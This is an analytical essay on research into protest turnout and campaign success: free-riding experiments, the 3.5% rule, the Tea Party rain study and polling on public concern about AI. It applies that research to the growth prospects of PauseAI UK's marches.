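In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola and colleagues tested how large a committed minority must be to change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a photograph of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one.

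Minorities smaller than about 25% failed to change the name the group used for the face. At about 25% or more, most of the other members switched to the minority's name, and one extra confederate could make the difference. This is good evidence that tipping points occur in real groups as well as in mathematical models.

The naming game is weak evidence about protest, though, because it is designed so that players gain only by matching each other, and nobody can benefit from leaving the new name to others. Players also don't care which name wins, lose nothing by switching, and learn within seconds whether they chose well. Someone deciding whether to march has opinions about the cause, would have to give up a Saturday, and will share in any success even if they stay at home. The percentage doesn't transfer either. A quarter of a group of 24 is six people, while a quarter of Britain is about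 17 million, all of whom would have to be committed before anyone else moved.

### Spain, May 2011

In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network* (2011), Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues looked for these patterns in a real mobilisation. On 15 May 2011, tens of thousands of people demonstrated in 59 Spanish cities against political alienation and the handling of the economic crisis. The researchers tracked 87,569 Twitter users and 581,750 protest messages from 25 April to 25 May. They counted a user as having joined at their first tweet about the protest, and measured how many of the accounts that user followed had already tweeted about it by then.

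"The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network", a study of Twitter users during Spain's May 2011 protests, found signs of social influence and of complex contagion, in which people join after seeing several others do so. The earliest participants had no typical position in the network, while the users whose messages travelled furthest tended to be more central. The people who start a protest therefore seem to differ from those who spread the word about it.

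Tweeting is much easier than marching, and the timing of tweets can't fully separate influence from shared news. If a user tweets an hour after five friends do, all six may have watched the same broadcast. Larger datasets have the same problem. *Protests*, by Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, found that movements spread geographically, spike and then fall off, based on 1.2 million protest events between 1980 and 2020. This pattern could occur because people copy each other or because they are angry about the same thing.

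Hundreds of existing organisations, from local associations to branches of Ecologists in Action, had joined the online platform that called the Spanish march, according to *Broadcasters and Hidden Influentials in Online Protest Diffusion* (2012). The protests therefore did not spread through strangers on Twitter alone.

### Hong Kong students who stayed at home

To test whether expected turnout itself changes people's decisions, researchers have to change only the expectation. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) did this in Hong Kong, where democrats marched every 1 July against the rule of the Chinese Communist Party. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and what share of the other students in the study they thought were planning to go. In fact, 17% were planning to go. The day before the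 march, the researchers gave that figure to a random two thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. The final sample was 1,234 students.

The information raised expectations among students who had guessed too low and lowered them among students who had guessed too high. In both groups, attendance moved the opposite way. Converted from the published percentages into people, the results look like this:

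| Student's first guess | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Overall, each percentage point added to a student's estimate of others' turnout lowered that student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 percentage points, so students treated others' participation as a substitute for their own.

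Only 37 students in the sample marched, so the result rests on few people. The rise in the bottom row is statistically strong, but the fall in the top row is significant only at the 10% level. Attendance was also self-reported. However, students who were told that the crowd was larger than they thought reported marching less, whereas a wish to please the researchers would presumably have led them to report marching more.

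### A safe march in a democracy

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, ran a similar experiment on the global climate strike of 20 September 2019, which is much closer to a pause march. They recruited 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne from market research panels, measured what share of the other respondents each person expected to attend, and used randomly assigned information to shift those beliefs. In their model, the probability of taking part is

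Pr(a = 1) = Φ(α + βb + γx),

where b is the expected participation of others, x stands for personal characteristics, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A positive β means complements and a negative β means substitutes. They found substitutes again. On average, one extra percentage point of expected participation lowered a person's own probability of attending by 0.67 points.

That slope can hold only over a narrow range, because it implies that raising someone's expectation by 30 points would cut their chance of attending by 20 points, and only 11% of the sample attended at all. The direction of the effect matters more than its size, and the direction is the same as in Hong Kong.

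The 2019 strike was nevertheless the largest climate protest in history, with a reported 7.6 million participants in 185 countries. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Let a be the share of people who would come if they expected nobody else, and suppose that each extra point of expected turnout changes actual turnout by s points. If people's expectations prove correct, turnout r satisfies

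r = a + sr, so r = a/(1 − s).

If a is 10% and s is −0.67, turnout is 6%. Free-riding shrinks the crowd by two fifths, but anything that raises a still raises turnout. If s were 0.5, the same a would give a turnout of 20%. A cascade requires s to be above 1 over some range, so that each group of joiners brings in a larger one. Evidence that participation is a complement, meaning that s is above 0, therefore doesn't show that a cascade is possible.

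Free-riding also appears in quieter kinds of activism, such as canvassing. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) worked with a major European party during a national election and told canvassers how many of their peers intended to canvass. Those who had underestimated the number planned to canvass less after learning it, and did canvass less.

### Two German crowds that reacted differently

Some of the same researchers found one group of protesters who were more likely to join when they expected more people on their side to turn out. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) studied rallies by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, along with the left-leaning counter-protests. They recruited 567 likely AfD marchers and 897 likely counter-protesters through Facebook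 ads. Each person saw either a low or a high expert forecast of turnout on their own side (5,000 or 10,000 in Berlin, and 1,000 or 3,000 in Erfurt).

The high forecast made AfD supporters 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would go, a fall of 15%. It made left-leaning respondents 5.8 points more likely to say so, a rise of 23%. To measure actual attendance, the researchers asked people to send a photograph of themselves at the protest, but few did so in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. In the Berlin photographs, the effects have the same direction as those on stated intentions for both groups, but the effect is only marginally significant on the left and not significant on the right.

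Hager and colleagues think that social motives explain the difference. The left-leaning respondents knew more people who had protested and were more likely to call protests fun. Berlin's nightclubs had organised a procession with electronic music, while the AfD offered speeches. In a separate national survey, 43% said they would praise the Berlin counter-protesters and 24% said they would scorn them, while 20% would praise the AfD marchers and 54% would scorn them. Potential counter-protesters may therefore have expected a bigger crowd to mean a better party and more approval, while potential AfD marchers may have expected it to mean more disapproval. But the two groups differed in many other ways, and the researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance.

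The left's response was also small compared with what a cascade would need. If the 5.8-point effect applied in Berlin and everyone acted on their intentions, a forecast of 5,000 extra marchers would bring out 5,000 more only if the city had about 86,000 people as responsive as those in the sample. These people were unusually committed. Hager and colleagues report that they had attended five protests on average and that 34% were already certain to go to one of the two rallies.

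### Friends bring people back

Cantoni's team returned to Hong Kong to study what makes people keep protesting (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021, *Persistent Political Engagement*). They offered randomly chosen students HK$350 (about US$45) to help estimate the size of the 2017 march, which required attending. They varied how many students in each group, usually defined by subject and year, received the offer. The 849 students in the final sample reported whether they had marched in 2017 and whether they had marched in 2018, when the team offered no payment.

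The offer of money raised attendance at the 2017 march by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%. A year later, students who had received the offer were still about 5 points more likely to march than those who hadn't.

The lasting effect depended on how many others in a student's group had also received the offer. When three quarters of a group had received it, those students were about 8 percentage points more likely than their other classmates to march in 2018. The difference was about 3 points when half had received it, and there was no lasting gain when almost nobody else had. Students who received the offer in the heavily treated groups also reported more new or stronger friendships with politically active people, and those among them who planned to march were the most likely to turn up.

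The friendship explanation is plausible but not proven. The gain in friendships was slightly larger where half of the group had received the offer, but the gain in attendance was larger where three quarters had. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that social groups are the way to build a movement that lasts longer than one protest.

In Bursztyn and colleagues' study, marching together made people more likely to march again, but seeing classmates march did not visibly recruit anyone. In 2017 the offer worked equally well however many classmates had also received it, and classmates without an offer were not noticeably more likely to march alongside those who had one. The results therefore support only part of what the researchers loosely suggest, which is that people are more likely to protest when their friends do and less likely when strangers do.

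### What could reconcile the findings

Friends and strangers probably influence people differently. Someone who hears that 50,000 strangers will march may conclude that the march doesn't need one more person. A friend who is going offers company, knows where to meet, and may later ask why that person stayed home. Cantoni and colleagues cite studies finding that Chilean students protested more when their peers did, and that the spread of a social network in Russia and of mobile phones in Africa raised turnout. They note that these studies can't separate the effect of others' turnout from that of learning when and where to go, or how bad things are.

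The risk of punishment can make people more or less likely to join a large protest. If a regime punishes every protest, a large crowd protects its members, since the police can't arrest everyone. Kuran wrote about revolutions against such regimes, where it makes sense that people are more likely to join when they expect others to. In 2016 the Hong Kong authorities tolerated small marches, and the students believed that larger ones were more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. In Berlin or London the police will probably leave a peaceful march alone whatever its size, so size should have little effect on the risk of joining.

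People also march to show who they are, and being one of 200 marchers shows more commitment than being one of 200,000. In Hong Kong, the students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought tended to have more strongly anti-authoritarian friends, who would presumably have been impressed that they marched. But where the public admires the marchers, as many Germans admired the Berlin counter-protesters, people may prefer to be seen in a larger, more visible crowd.

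People's decisions to join may also depend on whether they think one more person matters. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that a march may need to reach a certain size to show that the movement is strong. Well below that size, each new marcher could encourage others by making success look more achievable. Near it, people may decide that the march no longer needs them. Seeing others protest could therefore encourage people to join while a movement is tiny but discourage them once it is established, and an experiment at one size would miss the change.

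All these experiments told people privately about a march that had not happened yet. After a large march, people know that their neighbours saw it too. *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* (Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues, 2025), which reports a field experiment with 5,200 women in Kyrgyzstan, argues that correcting people's beliefs in private may not change their behaviour if they think everyone else is still mistaken. A big march in June could also convince people that an issue is serious and bring them out in September, as in Lohmann's account of Leipzig, but an experiment that sends people a forecast the day before a march can't measure that effect.

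### A march about AI in London

Predictions about a pause march have to be inferred from protests for other causes. Cantoni and colleagues expect high anticipated turnout to discourage people from joining mostly in long-running movements under governments that allow some protest, and to encourage them in one-off uprisings that either topple a dictator or fail. PauseAI UK's repeated, legal marches look much more like the first kind, and the climate strike experiment found that high anticipated turnout discouraged people in that kind of setting. A sympathiser who reads that a record crowd will march on Saturday may well decide not to go.

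Pause marches are small, which is a reason to expect less free-riding. The lowest forecast in the German experiment was 1,000, about the most that any pause march has drawn. Few people who want a global halt to AI development can believe that 300 marchers are enough to achieve it. At that scale, a higher forecast might even raise turnout by making the march look less eccentric. If so, the effect should weaken as marches grow, which is when a cascade would most depend on it.

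Among the German respondents, a high forecast had a more favourable effect on experienced protesters than on inexperienced ones, and Miller reports that many PauseAI UK members are new to campaigning. Newcomers with no friends in the movement are probably the most likely to leave protesting to others, which may partly explain why so few of the people who signed up in September marched in November. A persuasive headline can be enough to get someone to sign up, but they may not march unless two or three friends are also going.

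If that is right, organisers would do better to recruit whole friendship groups, courses or workplaces than to advertise the expected size of the crowd. The personal ties that Krueger noticed among the San Francisco marchers fit this, but they could equally mean that the organisers reached only their own friends.

PauseAI UK has a long enough list of sign-ups to test the question directly. It could tell a random half of them how many people have registered for the next march, tell the other half only the time and place, and compare how many from each half attend. If about 5% normally attend, it would need roughly 7,600 people in each half to reliably detect a difference of one percentage point. It could also invite a third group to come with two friends.

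## How many participants have campaigns needed to win?

Studies of protest in democracies are the best guide to how many participants a movement for a pause would need, although they don't produce a single number. Activists often cite the "3.5% rule", which the political scientist Erica Chenoweth presented in a 2013 talk. It holds that a campaign wins if 3.5% of a country's people take part at its peak. That would mean about 12 million people in the United States or 2.4 million in the United Kingdom, and the UK figure is roughly 2,400 times the size of PauseAI UK's largest march. But the rule is based on attempts to topple governments, expel occupiers or break away from a state, so it doesn't show how many people a movement with a different aim would need.

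### How NAVCO counts campaigns

In 2006 Chenoweth was finishing a doctorate on terrorism and doubted that peaceful resistance worked better than armed revolt, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Maria Stephan, another political scientist, challenged Chenoweth to design a test. Together they built NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), a dataset of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The latest version covers 627 campaigns up to 2021, according to the Ash Center's *The Breakdown with Erica Chenoweth and Steve Levitsky (Tenth Session)*.

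*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) defines a campaign as a series of connected actions with a political aim and at least 1,000 participants. A campaign could last days or years, but it needed recognisable leaders, which ruled out spontaneous riots. The researchers collected nonviolent cases from earlier research and asked experts to identify any that were missing. All but about ten campaigns sought to end a regime, an occupation or rule by another state. Stephan and Chenoweth left out the American civil rights movement, which sought reform.

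A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result. 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones met that test. Later versions of the test require success within a year of the campaign's peak. India's independence movement counts as only a partial success under this rule because Britain took more than a year to leave. A pause movement whose biggest march led to a treaty three years later would not count as a full success either.

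In the 3.5% rule, peak participation is the number of people at a campaign's largest single event, divided by the country's population. Ten marches of 100,000 people therefore count as 100,000, not a million. These numbers are often rough. According to *Selection from the NAVCO dataset v. 2.0*, NAVCO 2.0 recorded campaign size only in broad bands, such as 100,000 to 499,999 people. In a country of 10 million, a campaign in that band could have involved anywhere from 1% to nearly 5% of the population. A later version of the dataset added more precise figures.

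### Where the 3.5% line comes from

The political scientist Mark Lichbach suggested in *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995) that 5% of a population could bring down a government, but that free-riding would stop any movement from growing beyond that. Chenoweth later checked the idea against NAVCO and found that no campaign failed after 3.5% of the population joined its peak event.

To find such a line, write p for each campaign's peak participation as a share of the population, and sort the campaigns by p. The line L has to be high enough that every campaign above it succeeded, so

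L ≥ the largest p among the campaigns that failed.

The threshold therefore depends on the largest failed campaign, not on how the typical campaign fared, so a single new failure can raise it substantially. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, as Chenoweth reported in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020). A rule without exceptions would now need a threshold above 6%. Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as a second exception. Foreign allies helped both rulers, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain.

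Bahrain had only a little over a million people, so 6% was about 70,000, a crowd that can fit in one city. Several of the successes above the threshold also happened in small countries, including Estonia's Singing Revolution and Georgia's Rose Revolution. Nobody knows whether the same percentage would have the same effect in a country of 340 million, where reaching it would take thousands of separate crowds.

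Very few campaigns have ever involved more than 3.5% of the population, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that campaigns this large always win. If 20 such campaigns had each had a one in seven chance of failing, all 20 would still have won nearly 5% of the time, since (6/7)²⁰ is about 0.046. Even without Bahrain, the data could not have ruled out a substantial risk of failure for campaigns of this size.

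Chenoweth notes that most successful nonviolent mass movements won without ever mobilizing 3.5% of the population. Larger campaigns do win more often, but size may not be the only reason. Kuran's model implies that more people will protest against regimes that already look weak. Some of those regimes would have fallen to smaller protests.

### Aiming for 3.5%

Chenoweth's 2020 paper describes the 3.5% figure as a summary of past movements and warns that reaching it without building wider support does not guarantee success. Organisation, momentum and strategy probably matter about as much as numbers, and often develop before them. A movement that brings out millions has usually spent years training people and forming alliances, and the turnout partly reflects that work. Organisers who reach the same turnout without that preparation may lack the strength that earlier movements of that size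 had.

None of the movements in the original data was aiming for 3.5%, because the rule didn't exist yet. The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, quotes Chenoweth: "no one knows whether the rule will hold" once people try to reach it. Most of those movements also organised without social media. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that demonstrations create less sense of crisis now that organisers can fill the streets more easily. Lohmann's theory of protest in East Germany predicts much the same, because observers discount turnout they expected.

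Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful, with about 65% succeeding in the 1990s but less than 34% since 2010. Chenoweth attributes this partly to governments learning to keep their security forces loyal and to movements relying too heavily on street protest. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy has changed over time. An average over the whole twentieth century may therefore be a poor forecast for the 2030s, even for a revolution.

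NAVCO's best-known finding, that nonviolence works better than violence, is also disputed. Failed peaceful movements often leave few records, so a dataset is more likely to miss them than failed armed revolts. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book and found that adding one failed nonviolent campaign could, on average, overturn the main result. Dworschak cites Fabrice Lehoucq's list of 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that NAVCO had missed some cases but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria.

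Crabtree and Holbein (2026) say in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument. Chenoweth and Stephan's page for the book has carried an erratum and corrected tables since April 2026.

This dispute matters less to PauseAI, which is committed to nonviolence regardless of the statistics. It also has little effect on the 3.5% threshold, since historians are unlikely to have overlooked a failed movement that brought one person in thirty onto the streets. The failures missing from NAVCO were mostly small, so if anything, small campaigns have had worse odds than its data suggest.

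### Why a pause is a different kind of demand

Large crowds can bring down a dictator by making the police and army unwilling to obey. When Serbs converged on Belgrade in 2000 to force out Slobodan Milošević, police ignored an order to fire, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. This is plausible, because if 3.5% of the country is marching, an officer who knows 200 people will know about seven of the marchers on average. But British prime ministers don't rely on police shooting at marchers to stay in office, so a pause march can't work this way.

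A democratic government has to worry about votes instead. Under a dictatorship, a crowd of 3.5% of the population suggests that many more people sympathise but are too frightened to join. In Britain, a minister can read a poll to learn what the other 96.5% think, and some of those people may want AI companies to expand. Matthews (2020) raised a similar objection to Extinction Rebellion's use of the rule in its climate campaign, arguing in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* that the data are mainly about overthrowing autocrats, not changing policy in liberal democracies. Chenoweth agrees that the findings may not carry over to reform movements.

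Unlike a campaign against a single dictator, a campaign for a pause also needs more than one government to act. If 2.4 million people marched in London and the prime minister gave them everything they asked for, American and Chinese companies could still train new models. The British government could tighten its own laws and press for negotiations, but it could not stop development worldwide.

On the other hand, governments fight much harder to stay in power than to avoid a regulation, so a policy campaign may get part of what it wants with very few people. Miller reports that more than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter of August 2025, which criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. At the time, the group's protests drew a few dozen people. DeepMind had not given the British government's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a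 couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to its next major model. Miller thinks the letter may have helped. If so, the campaign won a real concession, though one far short of a pause.

Most mass movements seek reform rather than revolution. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) introduces a dataset of 2,734 episodes from 1955 to 2018, including campaigns for economic, environmental and social policies as well as revolutions. Each lasted more than a week and involved at least 1,000 people. The dataset records size, goals and outcomes, so researchers can compare reform campaigns with each other instead of applying a threshold derived from revolutions. However, it relies on English-language sources and probably misses many small failed campaigns, for the same reason that NAVCO does.

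### What rain did to the Tea Party

Even good data on reform campaigns may not show whether politicians who change course after a large protest are responding to the protest or to the public anger behind it. The cleanest way to separate the two is to find protests that were larger or smaller for reasons unrelated to politics.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared places where it rained on the day of the Tea Party's rallies with places that stayed dry, allowing for how likely each was to get rain at that time of year. The Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and government spending, held the rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns. Rain kept people at home, but it fell on conservative and liberal districts alike.

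The effect of one extra protester is then a ratio:

votes per protester = (difference in votes between dry and rainy places) / (difference in turnout between dry and rainy places).

For example, if dry weather added 100 people to a rally and the same place later cast 500 more Republican votes than a similar rainy one, each extra protester would have been worth five votes. (These numbers are made up to show the method.)

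Madestam and colleagues found that where it stayed dry that day, the local movement was stronger afterwards, more people supported its positions, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who weren't there. Members of Congress from places with larger rallies also voted more conservatively. Yet well under a million people turned out nationwide, less than a third of one per cent of the population.

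The Tea Party study is the best evidence here that the size of a protest can change policy in a democracy. It also found that a bigger first rally led to a bigger movement afterwards. The Hong Kong and German experiments looked at turnout on the day, and mostly found that people are less likely to join if they expect a large crowd. A movement could easily show both effects.

The ratio may overstate each protester's effect, because rain can shorten speeches and spoil television pictures as well as reduce attendance. Weather systems also cover many counties at once, so the data contain fewer independent comparisons than they seem to. And the Tea Party was pushing politicians in a direction that one of the two big parties already favoured, so its supporters could punish Democrats by voting Republican. A British or American voter who wants a pause has no large party to turn to. Even the Tea Party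 failed to stop the healthcare law it opposed most, which Congress passed in March 2010.

In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news items about a demonstration, varying how many people marched, how much they agreed with each other, how committed they were and how respectably they behaved. Numbers and agreement most influenced how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they said they would do. It is much easier for politicians to state their support in a survey than to vote against their party. Still, the result gives organisers a reason to care about agreement as well as turnout, since a joint march with several different demands may be larger but less persuasive.

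### What counts as a protest

Protests are hard to count, and two datasets can describe the same month very differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which Chenoweth helps to run, has recorded US demonstrations and their sizes since January 2017. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the consortium estimates that 2 million to 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025, at more than 2,150 sites. That is 0.6% to 1.4% of the population, or about 900 to 2,200 people per site, so the average protest was at least about as large as PauseAI UK's record march. Anyone applying the 3.5% rule would first have to decide whether to count these demonstrations as a single event.

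Swarthmore College's Global Nonviolent Action Database follows whole campaigns. Its researchers divide each campaign into six equal periods and note when allies joined or left, according to the database's *Coding Definitions*. They score campaigns out of ten, with six points for achieving the demands, one for surviving and three for growing. A group that survived and grew quickly but won none of its demands could therefore get four points, while NAVCO would classify it as a failure. The score is more useful than NAVCO's classification for studying whether movements grow as well as whether they win.

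The word "protest" itself has no agreed meaning. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared the rules that several datasets use. ACLED, a widely used record of political violence and protest around the world, requires at least three people. The Crowd Counting Consortium has no minimum. ACE, an older set of rules for extracting events from news text, asks for "a large number". Applied to five imaginary American events about AI, the rules give these results:

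| Event | ACLED | Crowd Counting Consortium | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with placards outside an AI lab | No | Yes | No |
| A march of 300 against an AI company | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A rally of 300 in favour of a pause treaty | No | Yes, as a "rally" | Unclear |
| A strike over AI by 300 office workers | No | No | Yes |
| An online protest by 10,000 people | No | Yes | Probably not |

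ACLED would record one protest and the Consortium four. The movement would look tiny in ACLED's data, while most of the people in the Consortium's total would have taken part from home. Halterman and Keith point out that neither definition is more accurate, because each suits a different purpose. But anyone who compares AI protests in one dataset with climate protests in another may be measuring a difference in definitions rather than in the movements. The third row is a particular problem for this movement. A march "against OpenAI" and a march "for a treaty" could involve the same people on the same street, but ACLED would count only one of them.

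### From 300 marchers to a million

PauseAI UK hopes to organise a march of a million people in Westminster. Miller calls the growth of its protests so far "(very) roughly exponential". If they kept doubling every seven months, turnout after t months would be

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/7), so t = 7 × log₂(N/N₀).

A march of one million people would be 3,333 times the size of the February 2026 march, which drew 300. Growing that much takes about 11.7 doublings (log₂ 3,333). If turnout doubled every seven months, it would reach one million after 82 months, in December 2032, and 2.4 million, or 3.5% of the population, about nine months later.

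November's march also had a large turnout and is reasonably comparable to February's. PauseAI UK helped to organise both, and both took place in central London on a Saturday. They were 266 days, or 8.7 months, apart. The doubling time is that gap divided by log₂ of the ratio of the marches' sizes, so it depends on which of the reported turnout figures is right.

| February turnout | November turnout | Doubling time | A million marchers by |
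|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,000 | 3.2 months | July 2029 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 5.0 months | January 2031 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 8.7 months | February 2034 |
| 300 | 500 | 11.9 months | September 2037 |

The first row counts only PauseAI's half of the February march, since Miller says PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers. The third row uses Pull the Plug's estimate for the whole day in February, and the last row takes the "hundreds" that Anadolu Ajansı reported in November to mean 500. None of these readings is absurd, and the projected date of a million-person march ranges from 2029 to 2037 depending on which one is used.

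A longer record doesn't help much, because a growth rate calculated from a handful of people depends largely on the exact starting number. Two people came to the first protest in 2023, and going from two to 1,000 by November 2026 implies a doubling time of between four and five months. One more person at that first protest would have made the starting figure 50% higher.

The choice of protests also affects how steadily turnout appears to grow. Organisers and journalists remember record turnouts, and a list of records can only go up. February 2025, when turnout fell, is easy to leave out because organisers rarely publicise a smaller march. The November protest also followed the news of AI break-ins and Coxon's resignation in September. A burst of sign-ups after alarming news can look like steady growth if there is only one large march before it and one after.

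Even perfect counts wouldn't be enough to tell whether the growth will last. Suppose PauseAI UK could never attract more than 20,000 marchers, and its growth slowed smoothly as it approached that limit. In a standard model of such growth (the logistic curve), turnout would rise from 300 to 1,000 almost exactly as it would with no limit, reaching 1,000 about eight days later. The two forecasts wouldn't clearly differ until the marches were several times larger than any so far.

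Miller also describes a route to influence that needs far fewer people. In that scenario, PauseAI UK has 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers who lobby their members of parliament whenever AI comes up, much as sugar producers lobby in the United States. That is about 15 volunteers for each of Britain's 650 constituencies, or 0.015% of the population. Miller has given no growth rate for volunteers, but if their number doubled every seven months, the rate given for crowds, the group would need nine doublings, or just over five years, to reach 10,000 from its core of around 20. Counting the 100 or so others who reliably turn up, it would need less than four years.

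## Why does wide public concern about AI bring so few people out?

Marches about AI are small compared with the number of people who are concerned about it. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, an American polling organisation, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Three weeks later, the national walkout brought about two dozen people to OpenAI's San Francisco office.

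Polls usually measure only opinion, and it is easier to hold an opinion than to make it a priority or find out about a protest. Someone can want AI to slow down but care much more about the price of food, and even a person who cares about AI more than anything may never hear about a march.

### What Americans think about the speed of AI

Worry about AI crosses party lines. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, and about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping it under human control. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026) reports that in March, 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, while 16% expected them to be mostly or entirely positive.

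Opinion about the speed of AI development seems to have changed little during 2026. Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests how political messages affect support for Democrats, asked a similar question in January. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that 57% chose "too fast", 26% "the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 15% "not sure". Among people who gave an opinion, 67% chose "too fast", compared with 66% in AP-NORC's September poll. The two organisations used different panels, so the comparison could hide a change of a few points. Any change seems to have been small, even though AI agents broke into companies' systems and tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK between the polls. If British opinion was as stable as American opinion, the sign-ups came from people who were already worried.

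Small changes in wording can move these numbers more than a year of news does. When Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 39% to 18%. When it asked about AI's "future development", optimists led by 44% to 41%. In addition, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing one in the next year for any reason. Everyone with the first concern should also have the second, so some people evidently started worrying when the question mentioned AI.

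### A ban that beats no rules and loses to some rules

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy body that describes its work as independent research, tested support for something close to a pause. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, including a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The institute published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

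| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban had 63% support against no regulation but 21% against mandatory standards, so at least 42% of voters chose it only when the alternative was no regulation. For them, the ban was a way to reject unregulated AI, which is also how the AI Policy Institute interprets the result.

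People supported a ban on local data centres more firmly than a ban on more powerful AI. When the alternative was allowing local data centres with no AI rules, 57% chose to ban them. That fell to 38% when the alternative was allowing them with safeguards, so the ban kept two thirds of its support when a milder option was offered, compared with one third for the ban on more powerful AI.

In the same survey, however, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is effectively a pause. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and this one came with no competing option. Still, support for a halt among the same 1,007 people was either 21% or 82% depending on the question, so PauseAI and an AI company could each fairly quote a different figure.

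The two options may also be more similar than they look. The standards had to include guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that no lab has adequately solved that problem. A government that strictly enforced such a standard might therefore stop the most advanced training runs. But most voters who prefer standards presumably expect AI development to continue under them and seem unlikely to march for a halt, so the 21% are the better guess at the movement's natural supporters.

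### Twenty-ninth out of 39

AI ranked only 29th in importance among the 39 issues Blue Rose tracked, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. The firm's latest surveys date from March 2026, so AI may have climbed since.

AI can rank low among public concerns even though eight in ten respondents told AP-NORC that human control should be a high priority. Respondents to that question could call every item on the list important, but in a ranking they have to weigh AI against rent and health care.

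AI does even worse on open-ended questions, because people have to think of it unprompted. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in late April to name the most important issue in their own words. Democrats' most common answers were the economy (27%), Iran, foreign policy and war (21%), and politics itself (17%). The service's polls have consistently put economic issues first, whether voters choose from a list or answer freely. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026) also put the economy ahead in July.

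Senior staff in Congress don't think voters care much about AI either. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), staffers picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6% included AI and data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. The staffers could be wrong, but a legislator whose staff say AI won't matter much to voters has little reason to act on it, whatever 64% of the public thinks about its speed.

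Other causes also compete for the people who do protest. In Pew's July survey, 42% of registered voters described their vote for Congress as a vote against President Trump. Someone who already spends several Saturdays a year at "No Kings" protests may not have time to protest about AI too.

But an average ranking matters less for a march than for an election. Britain has roughly 55 million adults. If one in a thousand cared about AI above everything else and turned up, the march would have 55,000 people, too few for a poll of ordinary size to detect. So the movement could grow fifty-fold while AI stayed in 29th place.

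Few people demonstrate about anything in a given year. Klandermans (2015) reports in *Collective Action* that between 2002 and 2010, a steady 6–7% of people in 16 European countries had joined a lawful demonstration in the previous twelve months, while about a quarter had signed a petition. If that still holds for Britain, about 3.6 million adults demonstrate each year. PauseAI UK's record march drew about one in 3,600 of them.

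### The Dutch march against cruise missiles

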